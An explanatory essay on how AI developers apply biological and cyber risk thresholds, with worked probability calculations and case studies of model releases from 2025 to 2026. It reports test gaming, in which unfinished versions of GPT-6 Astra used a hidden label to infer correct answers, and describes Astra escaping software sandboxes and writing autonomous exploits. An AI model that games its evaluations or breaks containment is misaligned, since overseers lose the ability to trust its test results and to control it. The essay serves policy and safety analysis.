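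In 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability or else protect the model. Under the 2026 recommendation, a model can have the ability as long as the developer can argue that its safeguards keep the danger low. The recommendation is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its competitors don't. For known weapons, Anthropic itself plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It must also discuss in each of its regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds.

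Some of the new thresholds can still be met while uncertainty remains. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that AI systems could seriously raise the odds of a later catastrophe. By contrast, the automated research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably linked to automation. The 2026 policy therefore uses both standards, depending on the threshold.

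Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it had no strong argument that the risk was either low or high, and slow laboratory trials did not settle the question. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

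Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Losing the default also makes the policy harder to enforce. Under the 2025 rule, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, outsiders knew what the company had to do next. Now they have to judge whether an argument is strong. The Risk Reports give them more material than before, but do not replace a rule that applied automatically when Anthropic admitted doubt.

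### One result under both standards

The same result can fail both to demonstrate an ability and to rule it out. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a hypothetical capability threshold were set at doubling a novice's chance of success, the interval would include values both below and above it.

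A lognormal approximation gives the chance that the true uplift is above 2. It assumes that the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve, which suits ratios because doubling and halving are changes of the same size on a log scale. The ends of the 95% interval, 0.74 and 2.62, have natural logarithms of −0.30 and 0.96. The midpoint of these logarithms is 0.33, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.39. They are 1.26 apart, and a 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.32.

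The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, about 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint ((0.69 − 0.33) ÷ 0.32). About 13% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. As a check, the same method gives an 85% chance that AI helps at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues calculated from their full statistical model.

A 13% probability that the model has reached the threshold is far too low for a researcher to claim with 95% confidence that it has, which would require a probability of at least 95%. It is also too high for a developer to rule this out at the 5% level, which would require a probability below 5%. The model therefore needs safeguards under the cannot-rule-out standard, even though it has not reached the threshold under the demonstrated-ability standard.

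The result depends on where the threshold lies, as the table shows.

| Invented threshold | Chance that the true uplift is higher | Demonstrated at 95%? | Ruled out at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any help at all) | 85% | No | No |
| 1.5 | 41% | No | No |
| 2 | 13% | No | No |
| 2.5 | 3.5% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9% | No | Yes |

At this level of confidence, the trial neither shows that AI helps at all nor rules out that it doubles the chance of success. For any threshold between about 0.8 and 2.4, the two standards give different results for the same model.

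More data would narrow this range. To rule out an uplift of 2 with the same midpoint, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.32 to 0.22. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so the trial would have needed roughly 2.1 times as many, or about 330 people instead of 153, which is large for a laboratory study but feasible.

A larger trial would not remove doubt about whether the trial is a good guide to real projects. The table lists the threshold of 2.5 as ruled out, with a 3.5% probability that the model is above it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trial is a poor guide, perhaps because real attackers have more time, and that in this case the model has a 50% chance of being above the threshold. The overall probability becomes 0.9 × 3.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 8%, and the developer can no longer rule it out. With these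 assumptions, even an infinitely large trial could not bring the probability below 5%. Anthropic's 2025 requirements on threat models and realistic effort addressed this kind of doubt, which a confidence interval leaves out.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

The 5% and 95% levels are conventions from scientific research, and neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor OpenAI's framework puts a percentage on its judgments. A better cut-off would depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the threshold, *L* the additional expected loss from leaving an over-threshold model unprotected, *e* the share of that loss that safeguards prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards.

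Without safeguards, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With them, the developer pays *C* and the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Safeguards are worthwhile if the total with them is smaller:

*p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* + *C* < *p* × *L*

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides gives a simpler condition:

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

The cut-off for *p* is therefore *C* ÷ (*L* × *e*). If *L* is 100, *e* is 0.5 and *C* is 1, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If *p* is 13%, as in the previous example, safeguards would prevent an expected loss of 6.5 at a cost of 1.

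All these numbers are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the decision.

| Assumptions | Cut-off for *p* | Are safeguards worthwhile at 13%? |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 100, *e* = 0.5, *C* = 1 | 2% | Yes |
| The possible loss is ten times larger | 0.2% | Yes |
| Safeguards prevent only a tenth of the loss | 10% | Yes, narrowly |
| Safeguards cost ten times as much | 20% | No |

The calculation supports acting on doubt only when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. A 13% chance might justify a filter on biology questions but not a measure ten times as burdensome, such as a long halt to development. The calculation can also justify more caution than a 5% cutoff would. With the original figures, a model with a 3% chance of being over the threshold should have safeguards, although a developer using the 5% cutoff would have ruled out the danger.

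The value of *e* depends partly on other companies' safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, one developer's safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Without these conditions, each company could cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

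The condition also assumes that all the danger begins at the threshold. A model just below the threshold may still help an attacker somewhat, and safeguards would reduce that risk too. Counting this benefit would lower the cut-off. The calculation also leaves out the option of delaying a release to gather better evidence. Delay is attractive when a short study could change the decision, but much less so when the study would take longer than the model stays current.

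No developer appears to have published such a calculation for any model. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low but substantially uncertain. It concluded that the company's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The reasons it gave are largely qualitative, so a reader who disagrees cannot tell whether they differ on the probability, the size of the harm or the effectiveness of the safeguards. Rough ranges for these quantities would make the dispute clearer, although nobody has good data on *L*, and precise figures would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

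### Objections to acting on doubt

The cannot-rule-out standard can require safeguards on a model without positive evidence that the model is dangerous, as Anthropic accepted in its footnote. If the standard is taken literally, no amount of testing is enough, because nobody can test every prompt to prove that a model lacks an ability under all circumstances.

The objection succeeds against a standard that requires certainty, but Anthropic's rule required less. A model that was not notably more capable than its fully assessed predecessor did not need more tests, and "sufficiently far below" allowed some remaining risk. The cost condition also requires *p* to exceed a set cut-off. If the cut-off were 2%, a model with a 0.1% chance of being over the threshold would not need safeguards.

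The main argument for acting without proof is that one of the two possible mistakes leads to a much larger loss than the other. With the original figures, protecting a harmless model leads to a loss of 1. Leaving an over-threshold model unprotected leads to a loss of 100, compared with 51 for a protected one (50 in remaining harm and 1 for the safeguards), so that mistake adds 49. A developer who waited for 95% confidence before adding safeguards would be treating needless safeguards as the far worse error.

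The default also affects a developer's incentive to test well. If safeguards applied only after a demonstration of danger, a company could avoid them by testing badly. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, a company that wants lighter safeguards has to pay for good tests. The incentive to do so weakens once the company has built the safeguards, because an expensive trial might then show only that they were unnecessary.

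That weakness contributes to another objection, that a temporary precaution tends to become permanent. Saturated tests make this more likely. Suppose a developer starts with a 13% probability that a model is over the threshold. On a useful test, 95% of over-threshold models pass and only 20% of others do. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 0.9%, and the developer can lift the safeguards. On a saturated test, every over-threshold model passes, along with 95% of the others. If the model passes, as it almost certainly will, the probability rises only from 13% to 13.6%, so the developer still doesn't know whether the safeguards are necessary.

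A developer can, in principle, remove precautionary protections if better evidence arrives. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company might turn off the ASL-3 measures if it found that a model was below the threshold. But to find this, Anthropic would need the same kind of evidence whose absence led it to apply the measures. Anthropic reported a similar problem outside biology in February 2026, when it said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

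Permanent safeguards are sometimes justified, though. If each new model is more capable than the last, it is also more likely to be over the threshold, so a developer should keep its safeguards even if it adopted them too early. The objection to permanence is strongest for an older or smaller model whose abilities stay the same while its tests become less informative. The standard can still allow lighter treatment of such models. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4, had not approached the ASL-3 thresholds.

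Early protections are also useful even if the first model to receive them is not dangerous. Anthropic wanted its safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to find faults that only practice would reveal. This experience offsets some of the burden of acting early. It is most valuable the first time, so it is a weaker reason for keeping the same safeguards on every later model.

Another objection is that a high tier becomes a weaker warning to outsiders if developers assign it whenever they have substantial doubt that a model is below the threshold. If ten models in a high tier each had an independent 13% chance of being over the threshold, 1.3 of them would be over it on average, and there would be about a one-in-four chance that none was. If developers instead required 95% confidence that a model was over the threshold, nine or ten of the ten would typically be over it.

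Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry, even though the same uncertainty had been enough for it to protect its own models. Both judgments can be reasonable under the cost condition, because rules for a whole industry cost far more than one company's filter, so a government may need a higher probability before it acts. The rules might also prevent more harm, which would lower the probability needed, but a government still has to justify them to people who cannot see the company's evidence.

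Developers can reduce the confusion by stating the grounds for a label. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. In its two statements about Astra in 2026, OpenAI also distinguished a danger it could not rule out from one it believed the model posed. Readers can easily miss the grounds because the tier has the same name in both cases. A developer could add "demonstrated" or "not ruled out" to the name, which would keep the warning accurate without weakening the safeguards.

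### Why the same rule does not suit AGI levels

Levels of AGI has the opposite default. Morris and colleagues base ratings on demonstrated performance, so a model stays at its current level until someone supplies evidence that it has reached a higher one.

Reversing this default would produce absurd ratings. Suppose a general ladder has 100 tasks, and a model must match the median skilled adult on 75 of them to count as Competent. Testers have tried 60 tasks, and the model passed 40. It falls well short if only demonstrated ability counts. Under a cannot-rule-out standard, it would count as Competent, because it might pass all 40 untested tasks and reach 80.

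If researchers then added 50 new tasks that nobody had tried, the model's highest possible share would rise from 80% to 87%, although nobody had learned anything about the model. An untested model would start at the top of the general scale, because nobody could rule out that it outperformed everyone at everything. Developers would have the best chance of a prestigious high rating if they published as few results as possible. Under risk tiers, the same lack of evidence places a burden on developers, which gives them a reason to test.

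The cost condition gives another reason to treat the scales differently. If no safeguards depend on an AGI level, a mistaken rating prevents none of the loss, so *e* is 0 and no value of *p* satisfies the condition. The mistake can still mislead customers, investors and governments about what a model can do.

This reasoning would change if a government attached duties to a level of AGI, such as a requirement for outside inspection. Those duties might prevent serious harm, so it could make sense for them to begin while the evidence was still uncertain. The government could require inspection of any model that might plausibly be Competent and still reserve that rating for models that had demonstrated that level.

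The lower-rung default can also mislead readers, who can mistake missing evidence for evidence of weakness. A model that has failed tests of long-term memory may receive the same rating as a model that nobody has tested, although only the failed tests are evidence about memory. This matters for the strongest models of late 2026, most of which have no published rating on the general ladders. Testers could avoid the confusion by listing untested abilities separately from failed tests.

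## How developers have applied the standard since 2025

When developers have been unsure whether a model reached a lower biological risk tier, they have usually applied that tier's safeguards. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same that summer for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Neither company appears to have established since whether those models needed the safeguards. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI went from doubt about GPT-6 Astra to a positive finding in 25 days. Much of the difference arises because testers can safely try more in cybersecurity than in biology.

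### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic planned its first use of ASL-3 before it had finished assessing Claude Opus 4. It had released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with ASL-2 protections because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of developing a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It therefore decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

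A second reason was Opus 4's test results. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. The planning trial's result was also close to the highest level Anthropic considered acceptable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, or a more dangerous flu.

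Much of this evidence compares Opus 4 with older models rather than with the threshold. It shows that Anthropic could no longer rely on its assessment of Sonnet 3.7, but it doesn't show that a novice with Opus 4 could make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged this gap, saying it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 and might return to ASL-2 if the older protections proved sufficient. It also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

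Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it determined that the model did not need ASL-4. Its policy required that determination for any model released under ASL-3. It left Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on Sonnet 3.7, while Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools more effectively and behaved more worryingly when experts red-teamed it.

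Critics also attacked the release over a promise Anthropic had made in the first edition of its policy, in September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to cover the dangerous abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the tests to warn of them. The edition of 14 May 2025, in force when Opus 4 came out, listed the abilities but lacked the detailed warning tests. The critics added that Anthropic's public history of the policy did not plainly mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

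An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time. The chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy must propose each change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body created to hold the company accountable.

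Whether Anthropic broke the promise depends partly on whether "reaching ASL-3" means finding that a model has crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had not done, or using the protections, which it had. The 2023 text is ambiguous because a level then described both a model and its protections. The promise was more clearly meant to ensure that a company knows how to recognise the next level of danger before it reaches the current one. Anthropic did assess Opus 4 against the ASL-4 thresholds, so it had some way of recognising them, but outsiders had no published warning tests they could use to check its answer. The criticism is therefore more persuasive as a complaint about disclosure than as a claim that Anthropic did not assess the model for ASL-4 dangers.

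Anthropic was still unsure about known weapons in February 2026, nine months after it released Opus 4, and had no strong argument that the biological risk from its models was either low or high. As far as its published reports show, it did not return Opus 4 to ASL-2 in the meantime. It eventually judged that a much later model met the lower threshold, but that is little evidence about Opus 4.

### ChatGPT agent

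On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of its o3 model that could browse the web, run code and read a user's files. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had previously argued that its products were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities, but its argument for the agent depended on safeguards.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because its earlier models had already been on the cusp of that tier and the agent was slightly better. It argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold.

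Suppose that a threshold stands at 60 on some scale, that the last model OpenAI examined closely scored 50, and that each release adds 3 points. Each release is only slightly better than the one before, but the fourth scores 62. A developer that checks only whether the newest model is much better than the last one will miss the crossing. This is a reason to compare a model with the threshold itself. It doesn't show which release crosses the threshold in practice, and OpenAI did not claim to know.

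The agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions. On errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below the median expert's 42%. On practical knowledge that people rarely write down, it beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80%. In cybersecurity, it performed about as well as o3 and did not reach the High tier.

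Eight SecureBio staff members found that the agent was roughly as good as o3 on most tasks, but better when a task required it to find and combine many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows where the agent had improved but exaggerates the overall gap. On 15 virology questions chosen for the same reason, the agent failed just as o3 had. During some of the other tests, it seemed to start answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's.

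OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They believed someone with an undergraduate knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts' evidence of uplift was therefore strongest for people more skilled than the novices described in the High threshold. But they warned that the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who kept trying.

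One outside analyst concluded that the agent performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High rating. The analyst argued that if the agent might be dangerous, o3 might be too. o3 had beaten nearly all the experts on SecureBio's virology test, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help.

Any threshold will separate some nearly equal models, so the similarity does not by itself show that OpenAI set the threshold in the wrong place. But the objection is a serious one under the cannot-rule-out standard. If High capability was as hard to rule out for o3 as for the agent, both should have had the safeguards, and OpenAI applied them three months late. OpenAI's framework did not require it to treat every doubtful model as High, which may explain the difference without justifying it.

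Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, publicly defended the decision. Quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), he accepted that the company could not be sure the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He also argued that materials are easier to get for a biological weapon than for a nuclear one, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could make that knowledge less scarce. Barak's argument explains why OpenAI took the doubt seriously, but the trial by Hong and colleagues later showed that access to expert-level advice does not guarantee success in the laboratory.

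News coverage can easily obscure this uncertainty. Nolan's article described OpenAI's precautionary approach, but its headline said the agent had "the ability to aid" the development of biological weapons. The article also said that a High rating means a model can give novices meaningful assistance. That is how the threshold is defined, but OpenAI had not found that the agent met it.

### GPT-5 and the doubt that remained

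Three weeks later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats that the company had no definitive evidence and describes the model as still "on the cusp" of the threshold. However, OpenAI now said its main reason for applying the rating was to be ready for future updates, which might be more capable.

SecureBio's results fit that explanation, because they show almost no increase in ability over o3. It ran each test ten times.

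| SecureBio test | GPT-5, reasoning version | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Very hard biology questions | 47.6% | 44.1% | No figure |

GPT-5 was slightly worse than o3 on three of the tests and slightly better on the fourth. The two models also performed similarly on longer tasks after OpenAI removed their tendency to refuse. On one of these, which involved designing DNA for virology, GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. SecureBio's specialists also found the two models broadly similar when questioning them by hand.

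Of the 2025 decisions, GPT-5's High rating is therefore the weakest evidence of a new danger. Outside testers could hardly distinguish GPT-5 from o3, which OpenAI had left below High, and the rating does not mean that OpenAI found GPT-5 more dangerous. The decision makes more sense as preparation. OpenAI planned to update GPT-5, and it would have been awkward to remove the safeguards after the agent's release only to restore them for a later version.

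OpenAI still had doubts about its models' biological ability more than a year later. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, the company concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High in biology, and added that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. It drew on four tests, each with a threshold score that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability.

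| Test | Sign of High ability | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but one of those passes depended entirely on counting refusals as correct answers. It passed one of the first two tests and failed the other. OpenAI also suspected that the last two were saturated or nearly so, and was considering retiring them. Much stronger models had not produced a clear answer, partly because the tests could no longer give one. As in 2025, evidence was missing on whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

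### Google's early warning

Between OpenAI's two decisions, Google faced a similar question about Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasoned at greater length. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. An experimental version had taken hours on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the public version was much faster and reached bronze-medal standard.

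The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Google had fully reviewed Deep Think under its safety framework because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. Google found that the model might have reached the alert threshold for its first level of CBRN uplift, at which a model could significantly help people with few resources.

The alert threshold is below the critical level, and Google was not certain that Deep Think had reached even the alert threshold. The Decoder's description of the model as having "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" was therefore too strong. OpenAI had treated its agent as though it had crossed the threshold for High, whereas Google reported only that Deep Think might be close enough to the critical level to need a warning.

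Google later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more thoroughly because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the company's cyber alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to technology companies' published documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable and also reached the alert threshold, but Google concluded that it still did not provide the uplift required for the critical level. Google kept its protections in place.

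After an alert, a developer can thus find that a model has not reached the critical level and still keep its precautions in place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) dates from February, before Google added its tracked levels in April and before it announced Gemini 4. Its result should not be applied to Gemini 4, and its cyber finding does not settle the question about Deep Think in biology.

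### GPT-6 Astra and the tests that settled the doubt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important real-world systems and write working attacks for them, called zero-day exploits, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. Both conditions concern hardened targets, which are systems deliberately made difficult to attack.

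ExploitBench, one of the first tests, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards controlling the program. Astra scored 100%, but the test proved less useful than that score suggested. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered.

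To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra gained control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and wrote much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory cannot easily explain its success with these, so the results on this version were better evidence than the perfect score.

Other tests showed similar gains. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two in the table.

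| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, with four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software barriers of the kind used to contain programs | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

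These scores show that Astra was much stronger than a model in the High tier, but they don't establish that it met the definition of Critical. The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests in which Astra attacked widely used, well-protected software. It received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

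Astra's first target was a web browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective barrier, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of an operating system. In less than 12 hours, it found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

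OpenAI also reported evidence against its conclusion. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These results are compatible with OpenAI's own because Irregular used different targets and kept its tests off the public internet, whereas OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests allowed web access and ran for many hours. Still, OpenAI's demonstrations covered only one browser and one operating system, while the first condition for Critical refers to "many" systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence, but a stricter judge could have asked for more targets.

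Even with that reservation, the evidence on cyber abilities is far more direct than any in biology. Testers can let a model attack real software and see whether the attack works, but they have no equivalent test for biological weapons. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* similarly argues that dangerous cyber abilities had clearer warning signs and a better-defined threshold than biological abilities, which are harder to observe, measure and understand.

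OpenAI applied both standards to Astra in one system card. It determined that the model was Critical in cybersecurity but only treated it as High in biology. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) states the cybersecurity finding without qualification, in keeping with the change since August.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for approved cyber defenders and had fewer restrictions. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported that Anthropic judged the model to have reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic placed it below CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons of these kinds, but called that judgement "much less clear" than for any earlier model.

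The CB-1 rating was firmer than Anthropic's position on Opus 4. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds, the company had already judged that the earlier Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1, because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic thus moved from doubt to a positive judgement on known weapons over about a year and several generations of models. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, it did not settle the status of the model that had first raised the doubt.

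Anthropic judged that the threshold for novel weapons had not been crossed, but added protections anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this decision to argue that developers tend to judge hard-to-measure thresholds "not crossed". All the evidence concerns parts of the work, and a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to declare the threshold crossed, but only one missing or uncertain part to declare it not crossed. The essay stresses that this can happen without bad faith.

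A calculation shows how the bias could arise. Suppose a project has six essential parts, and experts are 85% confident that a model gives enough help with each. If the six judgements were independent, the experts could be only 38% confident that it gives enough help with all six (0.85⁶). "Not crossed" would then be the more likely answer, even though the model probably gives enough help with any given part.

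The bias may be smaller in practice. A model that helps with one part will often help with the others, so the judgements are not independent and the combined figure should be higher than 38%. A well-resourced team can also do some of the work without AI. CB-2 concerns a substitute for scarce experts, so a model's weakness matters much less if the team already has people who can cover it. The bias also does not appear at every threshold. Developers applied a higher tier to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 because evidence was missing.

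The criticism is more convincing for the upper biological thresholds. OpenAI similarly concluded that Astra had not reached Critical, after the model fell short on four tests of biological prediction related to that level. In one, it had to predict how changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function. Astra scored 0.40, against a provisional mark of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI acknowledged that such marks are difficult to set and said it expects to change them. It was also retiring two older tests, partly because they were faulty. In one, unfinished versions of the model had used a hidden label to work out how many answers were correct. Low scores on provisional tests are some evidence that a model is below Critical, but that conclusion could still be wrong in the way the essay describes.

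A judgement that had become "much less clear" might not have satisfied Anthropic's 2025 rule, but the company had dropped that rule by June 2026. The extra protections for novel weapons were therefore voluntary, and no published trigger would have required Anthropic to apply them to its next model.

The essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as firm limits and adding warning levels between them. A warning level might depend on how quickly participants finish a task in an uplift trial, or on how much a person has to correct a model's work. Developers would commit to the figures before seeing any results, and evidence about one obstacle would be enough to require more protection. Google's alert thresholds already follow part of this design. Choosing the levels is difficult, and the essay leaves that to people with more expertise. A badly chosen level would repeat the problem of saturated tests,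 because every new model would trigger it and the warning would soon mean little.

Outside reviewers have given Anthropic's negative judgements some support. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence on a later model, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2, and agrees that it is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. This makes it less likely that Anthropic stretched weak evidence to reach a convenient answer. But the reviewers found that the decision depended too heavily on slow, subjective assessments by a few experts, and they suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability in one automated test. They could judge only what Anthropic had published, so their agreement is not a second assessment of the model.

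In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find some way to ignore the result. He also expects a developer to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically has not. He takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally", and would prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count.

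The second half of Mowshowitz's prediction resembles what Anthropic did for novel weapons in June. There is less support for the first half, since the 2026 revision of CB-2 appears to make the threshold easier to cross by including damage on the scale of COVID-19. His broader concern remains, because a developer that can revise the wording and choose its own response has considerable freedom to be stricter or more lenient.

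### The decisions compared

In the table, "determined" means the developer stated a conclusion about the threshold, and "treated as" means it applied the tier's safeguards without reaching a conclusion.

| Model | Date | Risk | Status | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Treated as over the threshold | Not settled; Anthropic still saw a "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026 |
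| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High in biology | Treated as High | Not settled |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | CBRN uplift | May have reached the alert threshold | Left open at release |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 7 August 2025 | High in biology | Treated as High | Not settled |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber uplift | Determined: alert reached, critical level not reached | Google kept its protections |
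| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | CB-1, known weapons | Determined: reached | Followed a "likely crossed" judgement on Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | CB-2, novel weapons | Determined: not reached, with protections added | Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule out | Determined: Critical, on 1 September 2026 |
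| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | High in biology | Treated as High | OpenAI said laboratory trials might change the rating |

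## What a higher risk tier changes in practice

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections left most uses of Claude Opus 4 unrestricted. At first, the filters that block answers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic expected the filters to wrongly block only a narrow range of traffic, so people who used the model to write software or summarise contracts had little reason to notice the change. Safeguards against misuse roughly match the danger that put a model in its tier, but some are broader. Some filters have blocked nearly all of biology, and OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cybersecurity can interrupt work in any field.

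### The ASL-3 measures

The main ASL-3 measure is a set of classifiers. These are language models that check what a user sends and what Claude writes, and stop an answer if they detect dangerous content. To train them, Anthropic described uses it prohibits, uses it might permit but that are relevant to a biological threat, and uses that are clearly acceptable. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind.

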